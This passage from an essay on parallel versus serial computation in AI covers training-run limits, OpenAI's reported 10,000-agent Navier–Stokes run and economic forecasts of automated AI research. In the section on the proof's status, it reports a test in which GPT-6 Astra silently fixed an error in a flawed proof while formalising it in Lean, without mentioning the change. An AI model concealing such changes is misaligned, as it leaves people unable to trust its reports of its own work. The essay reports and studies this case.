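Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the 1/g rule to the training of large AI models. Besides better hardware, a developer who waits can expect better algorithms and a larger budget. These growth rates add up, so the best run becomes shorter:

| What improves during the wait | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
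| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

If developers can add chips as money comes in, they don't have to wait for a larger budget before starting. The limit then returns to 3.6 years if only hardware and budgets improve. It stays much shorter if algorithms also improve, because the training method may be more or less fixed once a run begins. The last row was added in May 2026. In a separate update with newer growth rates for hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI estimated a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027.

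A run that can move completely to the newest machines has no such limit. Suppose someone rents the best hardware available at each moment for a constant sum. The total computation between the start t and the deadline T is then

[H(T) − H(t)]/g,

where H is the speed available at each time. An earlier start always adds something, though less and less. A run that starts 1/g before the deadline gets 63% of the computation of one that started in the distant past, and 1.7 times as much as a run of the same length that stays on its first machine.

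Searches by language models should be easy to move to another machine, because their progress consists mostly of text and files. The owner could also give an unfinished search to a better model, which is not possible with a half-trained network whose method is fixed. But much of the early work may be worth little by then if the new model could redo it in a fraction of the time.

Sevilla and colleagues also point out that people who rent hardware have a reason to wait as long as possible and then use a very large number of chips just before the deadline. This approach works for training and for searches that split easily into parallel parts, but not for a single long chain of reasoning.

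### Trading examples for steps in training

Researchers have measured how much extra computation it takes to shorten training time. Training changes a model's weights in steps, each starting from the weights produced by the last. Within a step, many machines can process different examples at once and average the resulting changes. Increasing the number of examples per step, called the batch size, makes the average more accurate, so the model needs fewer steps. Once the average is accurate enough, adding more examples has almost no benefit.

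*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes this trade-off with the relation

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1,

where S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance and E is the number of examples processed. Smin is the number of steps with an unlimited batch size, and Emin is the number of examples with very small batches. Their ratio, Emin/Smin, is the critical batch size. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

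Suppose Smin is 10,000 steps and Emin is 10 billion tokens, so the critical batch size is a million tokens:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1,010 billion |

If the number of machines grows with the batch, each step takes about the same time. Going from the first row to the second takes ten times as many machines, makes the run 5.5 times as fast, and uses less than twice the total compute. The next tenfold increase makes the run only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times the compute. Starting from the critical batch size, adding machines can never speed up the run as much as doubling the speed of each machine.

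In the 2018 experiments, the critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million. The researchers could predict it to within about a factor of ten from how much the changes computed from different examples differ. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size also rises during a run, so a developer can use more machines towards the end than at the start.

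Longer training runs can also use larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the critical batch size grows mostly with the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their measurements, in which the critical batch size for D training tokens is

22.91 · D^0.47 tokens.

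For a trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 10 million tokens and a run of 100,000 steps. For ten trillion, the batch is about 30 million tokens and the run is 340,000 steps. A run with ten times the data can therefore use about three times as many machines, but it needs 3.4 times as many sequential steps. Both examples are probably well beyond the measured range.

### How large a training run can get

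*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much computation a training run can use if it has to finish in three months. It assumes H100-era chips and the training methods of the time, and reduces the model to its matrix multiplications. It measures the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

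The chips could stay busy in runs of up to about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run of the time. Beyond that, they would spend more and more time waiting for data. The best specialised connections between machines would raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays would make it impossible to finish a run in three months, however many chips were used.

The first limit comes from dividing the work too finely. As in Steinhardt's analysis, smaller blocks reduce each chip's arithmetic faster than they reduce the data it has to move, so with enough chips, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

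Delays limit training because the steps must run one after another, and round numbers show roughly where the limit lies. If the delays in each step add up to at least 10 milliseconds, a three-month run can complete at most about 780 million steps. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the model can train on at most about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit.

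The limit depends strongly on the batch size. If a batch ten times as large worked equally well and the delays stayed the same, the model could train on ten times as many tokens and have ten times as many parameters, so the limit would rise a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore see larger batches, and models with fewer but wider layers, as the most important ways to raise the limit. They expect better connections between chips to raise it by at most a factor of a hundred. The later evidence that critical batch sizes grow with the amount of data suggests that the limit from delays could be well above 10³¹ if the trend continues that far. But their model leaves out some data movement, which makes its limits too optimistic.

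Training runs may soon be large enough to test the first limit. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 1.3 million H100 chips at their full rate, or about 3 million at a more realistic 40%. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and that a site in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million in November 2027. This fits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2024 forecast that the limit was about three years away. But the chips at these sites are newer than the H100, and Nvidia now links 72 of them closely in one rack instead of eight in one machine, so somewhat larger runs may still use them efficiently.

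Developers can also let the run take longer. In the rough calculation above, a nine-month run would allow three times as many steps as a three-month one, and therefore nine times as much computation, without faster chips or larger batches.

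## Records of very large parallel runs

Few developers have run thousands of copies on one problem and published the figures. The largest such run on record is probably OpenAI's. In September 2026, the company announced that a system of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Proving any one of the four versions of the official problem would settle it. In versions A and B, the motion always stays smooth. In versions C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid.

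OpenAI describes the effort in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. An internal model, still in training, was doing far better at mathematics than earlier ones, so they had it work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B and others on C and D.

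OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even with no outside force.

After this success, OpenAI judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to start from. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

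The groups first tried a range of approaches. Later, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance and ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. It proved version C on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the proof also gave version D. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

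The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. All the problems together took about 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages.

### Arithmetic from the totals

The figures in this table are calculations from OpenAI's rounded totals, not measurements that OpenAI published:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 880,000 hours, or about 100 years |
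| Tokens per agent | 130 billion / 10,000 | 13 million |
| Average output speed per agent | 13 million tokens / 88 hours | about 41 tokens per second |
| Time for one stream at 750 tokens per second | 130 billion / 750 | about 5.5 years |
| Speed one stream would need to finish in 88 hours | 130 billion / 88 hours | about 410,000 tokens per second |

The 100 agent-years are an upper limit for a group of this size, because OpenAI added agents during the run. It could not share the Euler result until the Euler agents had finished their 50 hours, which left at most 38 hours for the search that built on it. If all 10,000 agents ran only during those 38 hours, they used 43 agent-years and each wrote about 95 tokens per second. Either speed is ordinary for a commercial model. The token count may include smaller groups that worked on the problem without success, in which case the true speed per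 agent would be lower.

OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches 750 tokens per second. A single stream at that speed would need 5.5 years to write as much as the 10,000 agents wrote in four days. But a single agent would probably not have to write that much, because many of the 10,000 must have repeated one another's work or followed ideas that another agent had already found useless. Solving the problem could therefore take much less than 5.5 years.

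The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. Over 88 hours, each of the 10,000 agents sent a message about every 20 minutes on average. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at least about 95% of the pairs never exchanged any. OpenAI does not say who received the messages, but most agents seem to have worked largely alone or in small clusters. That would have avoided much of the overhead that larger teams had in controlled tests.

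OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is $6.5 million. These figures exclude the text the agents read, and OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do for the same computation.

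### Why the run does not measure a speedup

OpenAI did not run the same problem with a smaller group, of 100 or 1,000 agents, using the same model and prompts, so there is no second running time from which to measure a speedup. The published record is consistent with 1,000 agents needing 880 hours, which would make the speedup proportional to the number of agents, or 100 hours, which would mean the other nine tenths of the agents saved only half a day.

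The conditions also changed during the run. The agents finished with a better model than they started with, and nobody knows how much of the final progress came from that. People decided which problem got more agents and when the groups exchanged ideas. The agents then started from the Euler result, so the 88 hours do not measure how long 10,000 agents would take from the problem statement alone.

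OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes because it already looked promising, so the run also doesn't show that the 10,000 agents succeeded because of their number. If developers give the most agents to the problems closest to a solution, large groups will succeed more often than small ones even when the extra agents contribute nothing.

The timing gives a rough idea of which work had to wait for earlier results. If the final search really needed the Euler result, the effort had three consecutive stages: 50 hours for Euler, up to 38 hours for the search that built on it, and 17 hours for Lean. Unlimited agents in the middle stage could at best have cut the total from 105 hours to 67, a 1.6-fold speedup. Agents that were ten times as fast could have shortened all three stages, cutting the total to about 10.5 hours if the agents spent all their time writing. But more agents might also have shortened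 the Euler stage, and another group might have found a way to solve Navier–Stokes without the Euler result.

### How the proof stands

Most mathematicians seem to accept the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave them confidence in it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believe the proof is technically correct but find its 166 pages very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

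The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Under its rules, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

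Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean code and the written proof argue some steps differently. In one step, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The written proof relies on a sum whose terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, rather than the fourth as in Lean. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

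To show how this can happen, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it corrected the error without mentioning it and returned a valid proof of the same statement. A successful Lean check therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was sound.

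Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the Navier–Stokes result but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The agents had a written proof after 88 hours and a computer-checked proof after 105. If GPT-6 Astra had to find new arguments to get the code through the checker, the last 17 hours count as search time, not just translation.

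On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a stronger result, that a singularity can form with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. If they are right, at least some of the agents that OpenAI assigned to versions A and B were trying to prove something false. Separate groups could work on both sides at once, whereas a single agent would have had to guess which side to work on or switch between them.

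### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published results on the Euler equations with an external force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned from their work which direction to follow, and whether it had trained its model on the drafts they kept in Codex.

OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but it later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. At a press briefing covered by Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model had solved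 the Euler problem by totally different means. The magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly.

If any of their ideas reached the model, part of the search happened before the 88 hours began. Even the rumour helped, because it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems it might otherwise have thought it couldn't solve.

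### A fixed budget for each problem

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős trial gives a better idea of how often searches fail. Each of its 68 problems had a limit of $300 or 72 hours, and two were solved within that limit. Far more spending reportedly raised the total to five.

At the full budget, the 68 attempts would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Going by Willison's price, the Navier–Stokes run cost roughly 20,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem. The time limits were similar, at 72 and 88 hours, so the difference in cost came mainly from how much computation ran at once.

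$300 does not buy much parallel work. At $50 per million output tokens, the price used in Willison's estimate, it pays for 6 million tokens, which one copy writing 50 tokens per second would produce in 33 hours. A cheaper model would produce more tokens for the same money, but at $50 per million the trial tested roughly what one agent can do.

The larger spending reduced the share of unsolved problems only from 97% to 93%. Such a small drop is expected if most of the problems have a very low chance of being solved per attempt, or none at all with current models. These figures do not show whether more copies or longer runs led to the additional solutions, and better models or methods may have helped with the later ones.

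### A compiler and a port

Software projects show more clearly which stages can run in parallel. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

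The agents had no coordinator. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, so no other agent would start it. When it finished, it merged the others' changes with its own and uploaded the result. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one.

Sixteen agents were no better than one once they turned to compiling the Linux kernel. This was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs at the same time.

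The 16 agents wrote about 140 million tokens. If they ran continuously for two weeks, each averaged about 7 tokens per second. One copy writing 50 tokens per second without a break could have produced the same number in 32 days. The agents probably either spent much of the time reading code and waiting for builds and tests, or did not run the whole time.

In another large project, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. A port is easier to divide than a new program, because the old code shows what each part has to do and different agents can translate different files. But a translated file may depend on types and functions in many others, so a large part of the program has to be in place before it will compile. Until it compiles, nobody can run the tests and find the errors that arise between files. Adding agents speeds up the translation much more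 than this first complete build. Once there is a long list of separate errors, agents can again work in parallel to fix them.

### What made the work divisible

All these projects could use many agents without a person reading everything they wrote, because the work was easy to check. The compiler had the clearest checks, since a test either passes or fails within minutes. An incomplete mathematical proof is harder to check. OpenAI mentions Lean only after the agents had found their proof, so during the search they may have had to rely on one another's judgement. Once a proof is written in Lean, though, it is quick to check even if it is enormous. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

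The projects also had independent parts, whether versions of a theorem, failing tests or files of code. Someone usually had to find these parts first. Carlini used GCC to turn one task into many, which helped far more than adding agents would have. OpenAI's researchers similarly included easier problems, one of which turned out to be a useful step towards the harder one.

Carlini's agents merged code whenever they finished a task, while OpenAI let its groups work separately for some time before combining their ideas. Frequent merging prevents duplicate work, but waiting longer keeps the groups from all settling on the same approach, which matters more when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

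### Runs that nobody publishes

Developers have little reason to publish a search that cost millions of dollars and found nothing. More than half of OpenAI's 300 billion tokens went to problems for which it reported no result, although it moved agents off some of them before they had finished. About 170 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the only other solution OpenAI announced at the time was for Euler. At 41 tokens per second, the Euler agents would have written less than a billion tokens.

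Leaving out failures makes searches look faster as well as more successful. Suppose a large group of agents needs 1,000 hours on average to solve a certain kind of problem, with the same chance of success in every hour, and developers give up after 100 hours. About 9.5% of the attempts succeed, after 49 hours on average. Someone who saw only the successes would think such problems take about two days, when the true average is about six weeks.

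Successes can also be poorly documented. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. Estimating how much large groups of agents help would require the size, duration and outcome of every run, including those developers abandoned.

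## Economic estimates: more researchers or faster researchers

If AI systems take over AI research, a company could have far more researchers than it could hire, and each might think faster than a person. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could make progress self-reinforcing, because better systems would supply more research labour, which would produce still better systems. How fast this happens depends partly on how much research a million copies could do compared with fewer, faster ones.

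### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Many of these forecasts use a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form given by Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^(1 − β),

where N is the number of researchers working at once and δ is the productivity of one researcher. The parallelization exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones, which they call fishing out.

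One researcher working for twenty years is slowed only by β, while twenty researchers working for one year are slowed by both β and λ. If λ is 0.6, the twenty make as much progress in that year as one researcher would in about six years (20^0.6).

Suppose a copy that thinks k times as fast gets k years of work done in a year, so that speed counts in full. Normal copies then match it when N^λ = k, which takes k^(1/λ) copies:

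| Speed of the single fast copy | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 10 times | 27 | 46 | 316 | 2,150 |
| 50 times | 267 | 679 | 17,700 | 460,000 |

In this model enough copies can match any speed, but under Amdahl's law the speedup from adding processors has a limit. A constant λ therefore can't describe a job with a fixed serial share over a wide range of processor counts. If 5% of a job is serial, adding 1% more processors raises the speed by about 0.66% with ten processors, 0.16% with a hundred and 0.02% with a thousand. Someone who measured λ on small teams and applied it to a million copies could greatly overestimate their value.

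### Why nobody knows the exponent

If research labour and technology both grow at steady rates, the model implies that technology grows λ/β times as fast as research labour, so historical data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that λ can be estimated only jointly with the other exponents. For example, λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25 fit the same steady history. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would become four times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

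Forecasters therefore mostly guess. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use an exponent of 0.6 and write that they are "not aware of good evidence" for the value. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's site, in effect assume 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A falling exponent is at least more plausible than a constant one over such a range. One commenter on the post says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty they have heard of and recalls that it came from studies of software engineering.

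Experiments on tasks other than AI research give a wide range of values for λ. Stockfish running on 64 threads performed as well as a single thread about 32 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.83. Kimi's agent swarm was 4.5 times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to 0.65 if it used ten sub-agents and 0.33 if it used a hundred.

Figures for human researchers might not carry over to AI systems. A company that hires quickly may have to accept weaker candidates and train them, so some of the loss attributed to duplicated work (the "stepping on toes" effect) comes from a fall in researcher quality. Copies of a model don't have this problem, but they may duplicate one another's ideas more often than people do.

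### What the exponent does to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden imagine AI systems that replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold constant the computation available for experiments. In their simple model, labour and experiments contribute equally, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of effective labour. Thirty times the speed makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and thirty times the copies, with λ at 0.6, make it 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Together they give a 15-fold speedup.

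The copies and the speed multiply to 900 times the original labour. The next table applies the same model to other ways of getting the same 900-fold increase:

| Source of the extra labour | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at normal speed | 3.9 times | 7.7 times | 11 times |
| 30 copies at 30 times the speed | 11 times | 15 times | 18 times |
| 1 copy at 900 times the speed | 30 times | 30 times | 30 times |

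At λ = 0.6, it would still take about 290 copies at normal speed to match one copy running 30 times as fast. The need for experiments doesn't change this figure, because in the model it reduces the value of both kinds of labour in the same way.

Their actual forecast draws the initial speedup from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, based on several methods including surveys of researchers. A simulation then follows the feedback loop. Each time software doubles in quality, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of

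2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p is λ multiplied by labour's share of research, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, so p affects only how quickly the pace changes. With r at its median of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. The reduction is 1.7% if p is 0.15 and 6.7% if p is 0.6, the ends of their range. They also let r fall as software approaches its limits. Starting at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about seven doublings.

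On these assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They list p as the least important of their four main parameters.

That is partly because of how they handle the evidence. They infer r from growth rates, so when they change λ in the simulation, they hold r fixed, which implies a different β. This is reasonable as long as r is what people can measure. But if someone showed independently that β was 0.25, the value implied by their medians, then λ = 0.6 would give r = 1.2 and λ = 0.4 would give r = 0.8, so λ would determine whether progress accelerates.

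The forecast also draws the initial speedup separately from p, so a low λ doesn't reduce it. In the simple model, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 cuts that speedup from 15 to 11, and later progress would take about 40% longer. The estimate of r is also rough. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 to allow for more capable models and improvements after training, and then lower it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would no longer grow and returns should get worse over time.

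### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the value of fast AI researchers by asking how badly a company would do with slow ones. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computation, measured in years of work by an H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
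| Quality of staff | median of today's leading companies | mixed, as at such companies | like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as people, roughly the numbers in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. Greenblatt, the main writer, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that if losing speed, staff and quality slows progress that much, gaining them should speed it up at least about tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times.

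NormalCorp has five times SlowCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, the extra people are worth about the same in both steps, because 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.

A sceptic could answer that human researchers already use their computers well, so extra labour would add little even though less labour would hurt. Greenblatt replies by imagining aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly. They could make the same argument about their own speed, and judging by our experience, they would be wrong. He sees no reason to expect returns to drop off just above the human level without specific evidence that they do.

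A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, while today's methods are designed for a very different ratio. A company that had always had that ratio would have automated more of its experiments and made its training runs far more parallel. SlowCorp does badly partly because it has had no time to adapt, so its poor results overstate the value of more labour.

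The post anticipates part of this, noting that the computation available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without making labour or chips useless. Another commenter replied that the number of experiments near the largest current scale did not grow in the same way, because the largest models grew too. If only those experiments matter, 200,000 researchers would compete for very few of them. In the exchange, Greenblatt suggests working at a smaller scale, where researchers can run many experiments. The commenter doubted that this always works, since researchers might never have discovered reasoning models by experimenting on systems as small as GPT-2.

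Others worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as making them five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast and better at their work. This is a good defence of the 20-fold guess, but it would be a weak one for a company whose many AI researchers were no faster than people. With the post's own exponent of 0.3, the extra staff multiply research labour by 3.2 and the extra speed multiplies it by 50, so nearly all of the gain comes from speed and quality.

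One participant proposed drawing research as a network of dependent steps and calculating how much extra workers could shorten it. The longest chain in the network would be the serial depth S. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether research consists of a few long chains or many short ones that can run in parallel. A sceptic preferred to look at how parallel AI research already is and at exponents from economics. Those measure how present teams perform, but finding where the gains from adding workers would end requires something like the proposed network.

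### A cap on useful research effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects the assumption that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same proportion. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. So at any moment, there is a level of effort beyond which adding more doesn't help.

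He calls whatever raises this cap parallelization technology. For the factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, and for AI research it might be software that coordinates teams of agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. Trammell thinks the available effort has usually been smaller, which would explain why economists could leave out the cap. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

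Three outcomes are possible in his model after automation:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard forecasts hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

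Adding the cap to Davidson and Houlden's model gives a rough estimate of how fast the cap would have to rise for progress to accelerate. If the cap already limits research and grows by c percent for each 1% improvement in software, c must be greater than 1/r. With r = 1.2, the cap has to grow more than about 83% as fast as software, and with r = 3, more than a third as fast. Uncertainty about parallelization therefore matters most if the other returns to research are only just high enough for acceleration, as the median forecast assumes.

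Trammell gives two reasons why no number of chips can make AI research fully parallel. Experiments contain steps that must run in sequence, and researchers have to choose plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Researchers couldn't avoid these limits by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

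Trammell himself gives the best reply to his argument. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and context, share code and records directly, need no training period, and won't leave to found a competitor. Davidson and Houlden add that copies might exchange internal activations instead of text, and guess that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Moving from people to AI systems could therefore raise the cap a great deal. Trammell answers that the cap would rise this way only once, while the supply of researchers could keep growing.

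Whether that answer matters depends on the size of the jump. If copies could work together usefully in groups of a billion, software might reach its limits before the cap mattered. But if the jump took a company only from thousands of people to tens of thousands of copies, the cap could matter almost at once. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how many of them were needed.

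Identical copies may also be worse than people because they are less varied. Trammell notes that copies of today's models share their biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but that too would take research.

To measure the cap, he proposes fixed-length tests in which larger and larger groups of agents work on a problem such as training a small language model more efficiently. His accompanying paper also suggests studying past improvements to such a model. Researchers could have found these improvements simultaneously if each one works without the others, but probably had to find them in order if they help only in combination.

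### Speed, numbers and ability

Philosophers and AI researchers distinguished these advantages long before anyone could run large teams of agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a speed superintelligence, which can do what a human mind does but much faster, and a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A collective does best on problems that divide easily into parts. Bostrom's third kind, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

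Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier given the example of a mind a million times as fast as a human one, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he discussed how poorly people's abilities combine in large groups, using the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The game is better evidence about ability than about speed, and voting is a weak way to combine ideas, but it shows that a large group can lose to one much better player.

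Tadepalli objects to growth models on similar grounds. Measuring research labour with a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. More efficient software allows more copies to run, but adding copies doesn't help with tasks that the AI model can't do.

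In his model, the tasks left to people limit total research effort to

(human-only share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone, where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At his central value of 0.61, effort can rise at most 5.9-fold when people must still do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when they must do a tenth. If tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), the limits are 2 and 10, as in Amdahl's law. They hold whether the AI labour comes from more copies or faster ones.

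Tadepalli finds that, relative to research effort, AI has recently gained new tasks about three times as fast as acceleration requires. Efficiency has grown only 1.07 times as fast as required, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this share is not a probability, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Because extra copies come from efficiency, his result counts against forecasts that rely on more copies alone, though his measure also counts doing the same task better.

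The AI Futures Project similarly weights ability much more heavily than a count of copies would suggest. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* estimates that AI systems that excel at coding would speed up research 5-fold, and that systems that match the best human researchers in every part of the work would speed it up 417-fold.

### Waiting for experiments and people

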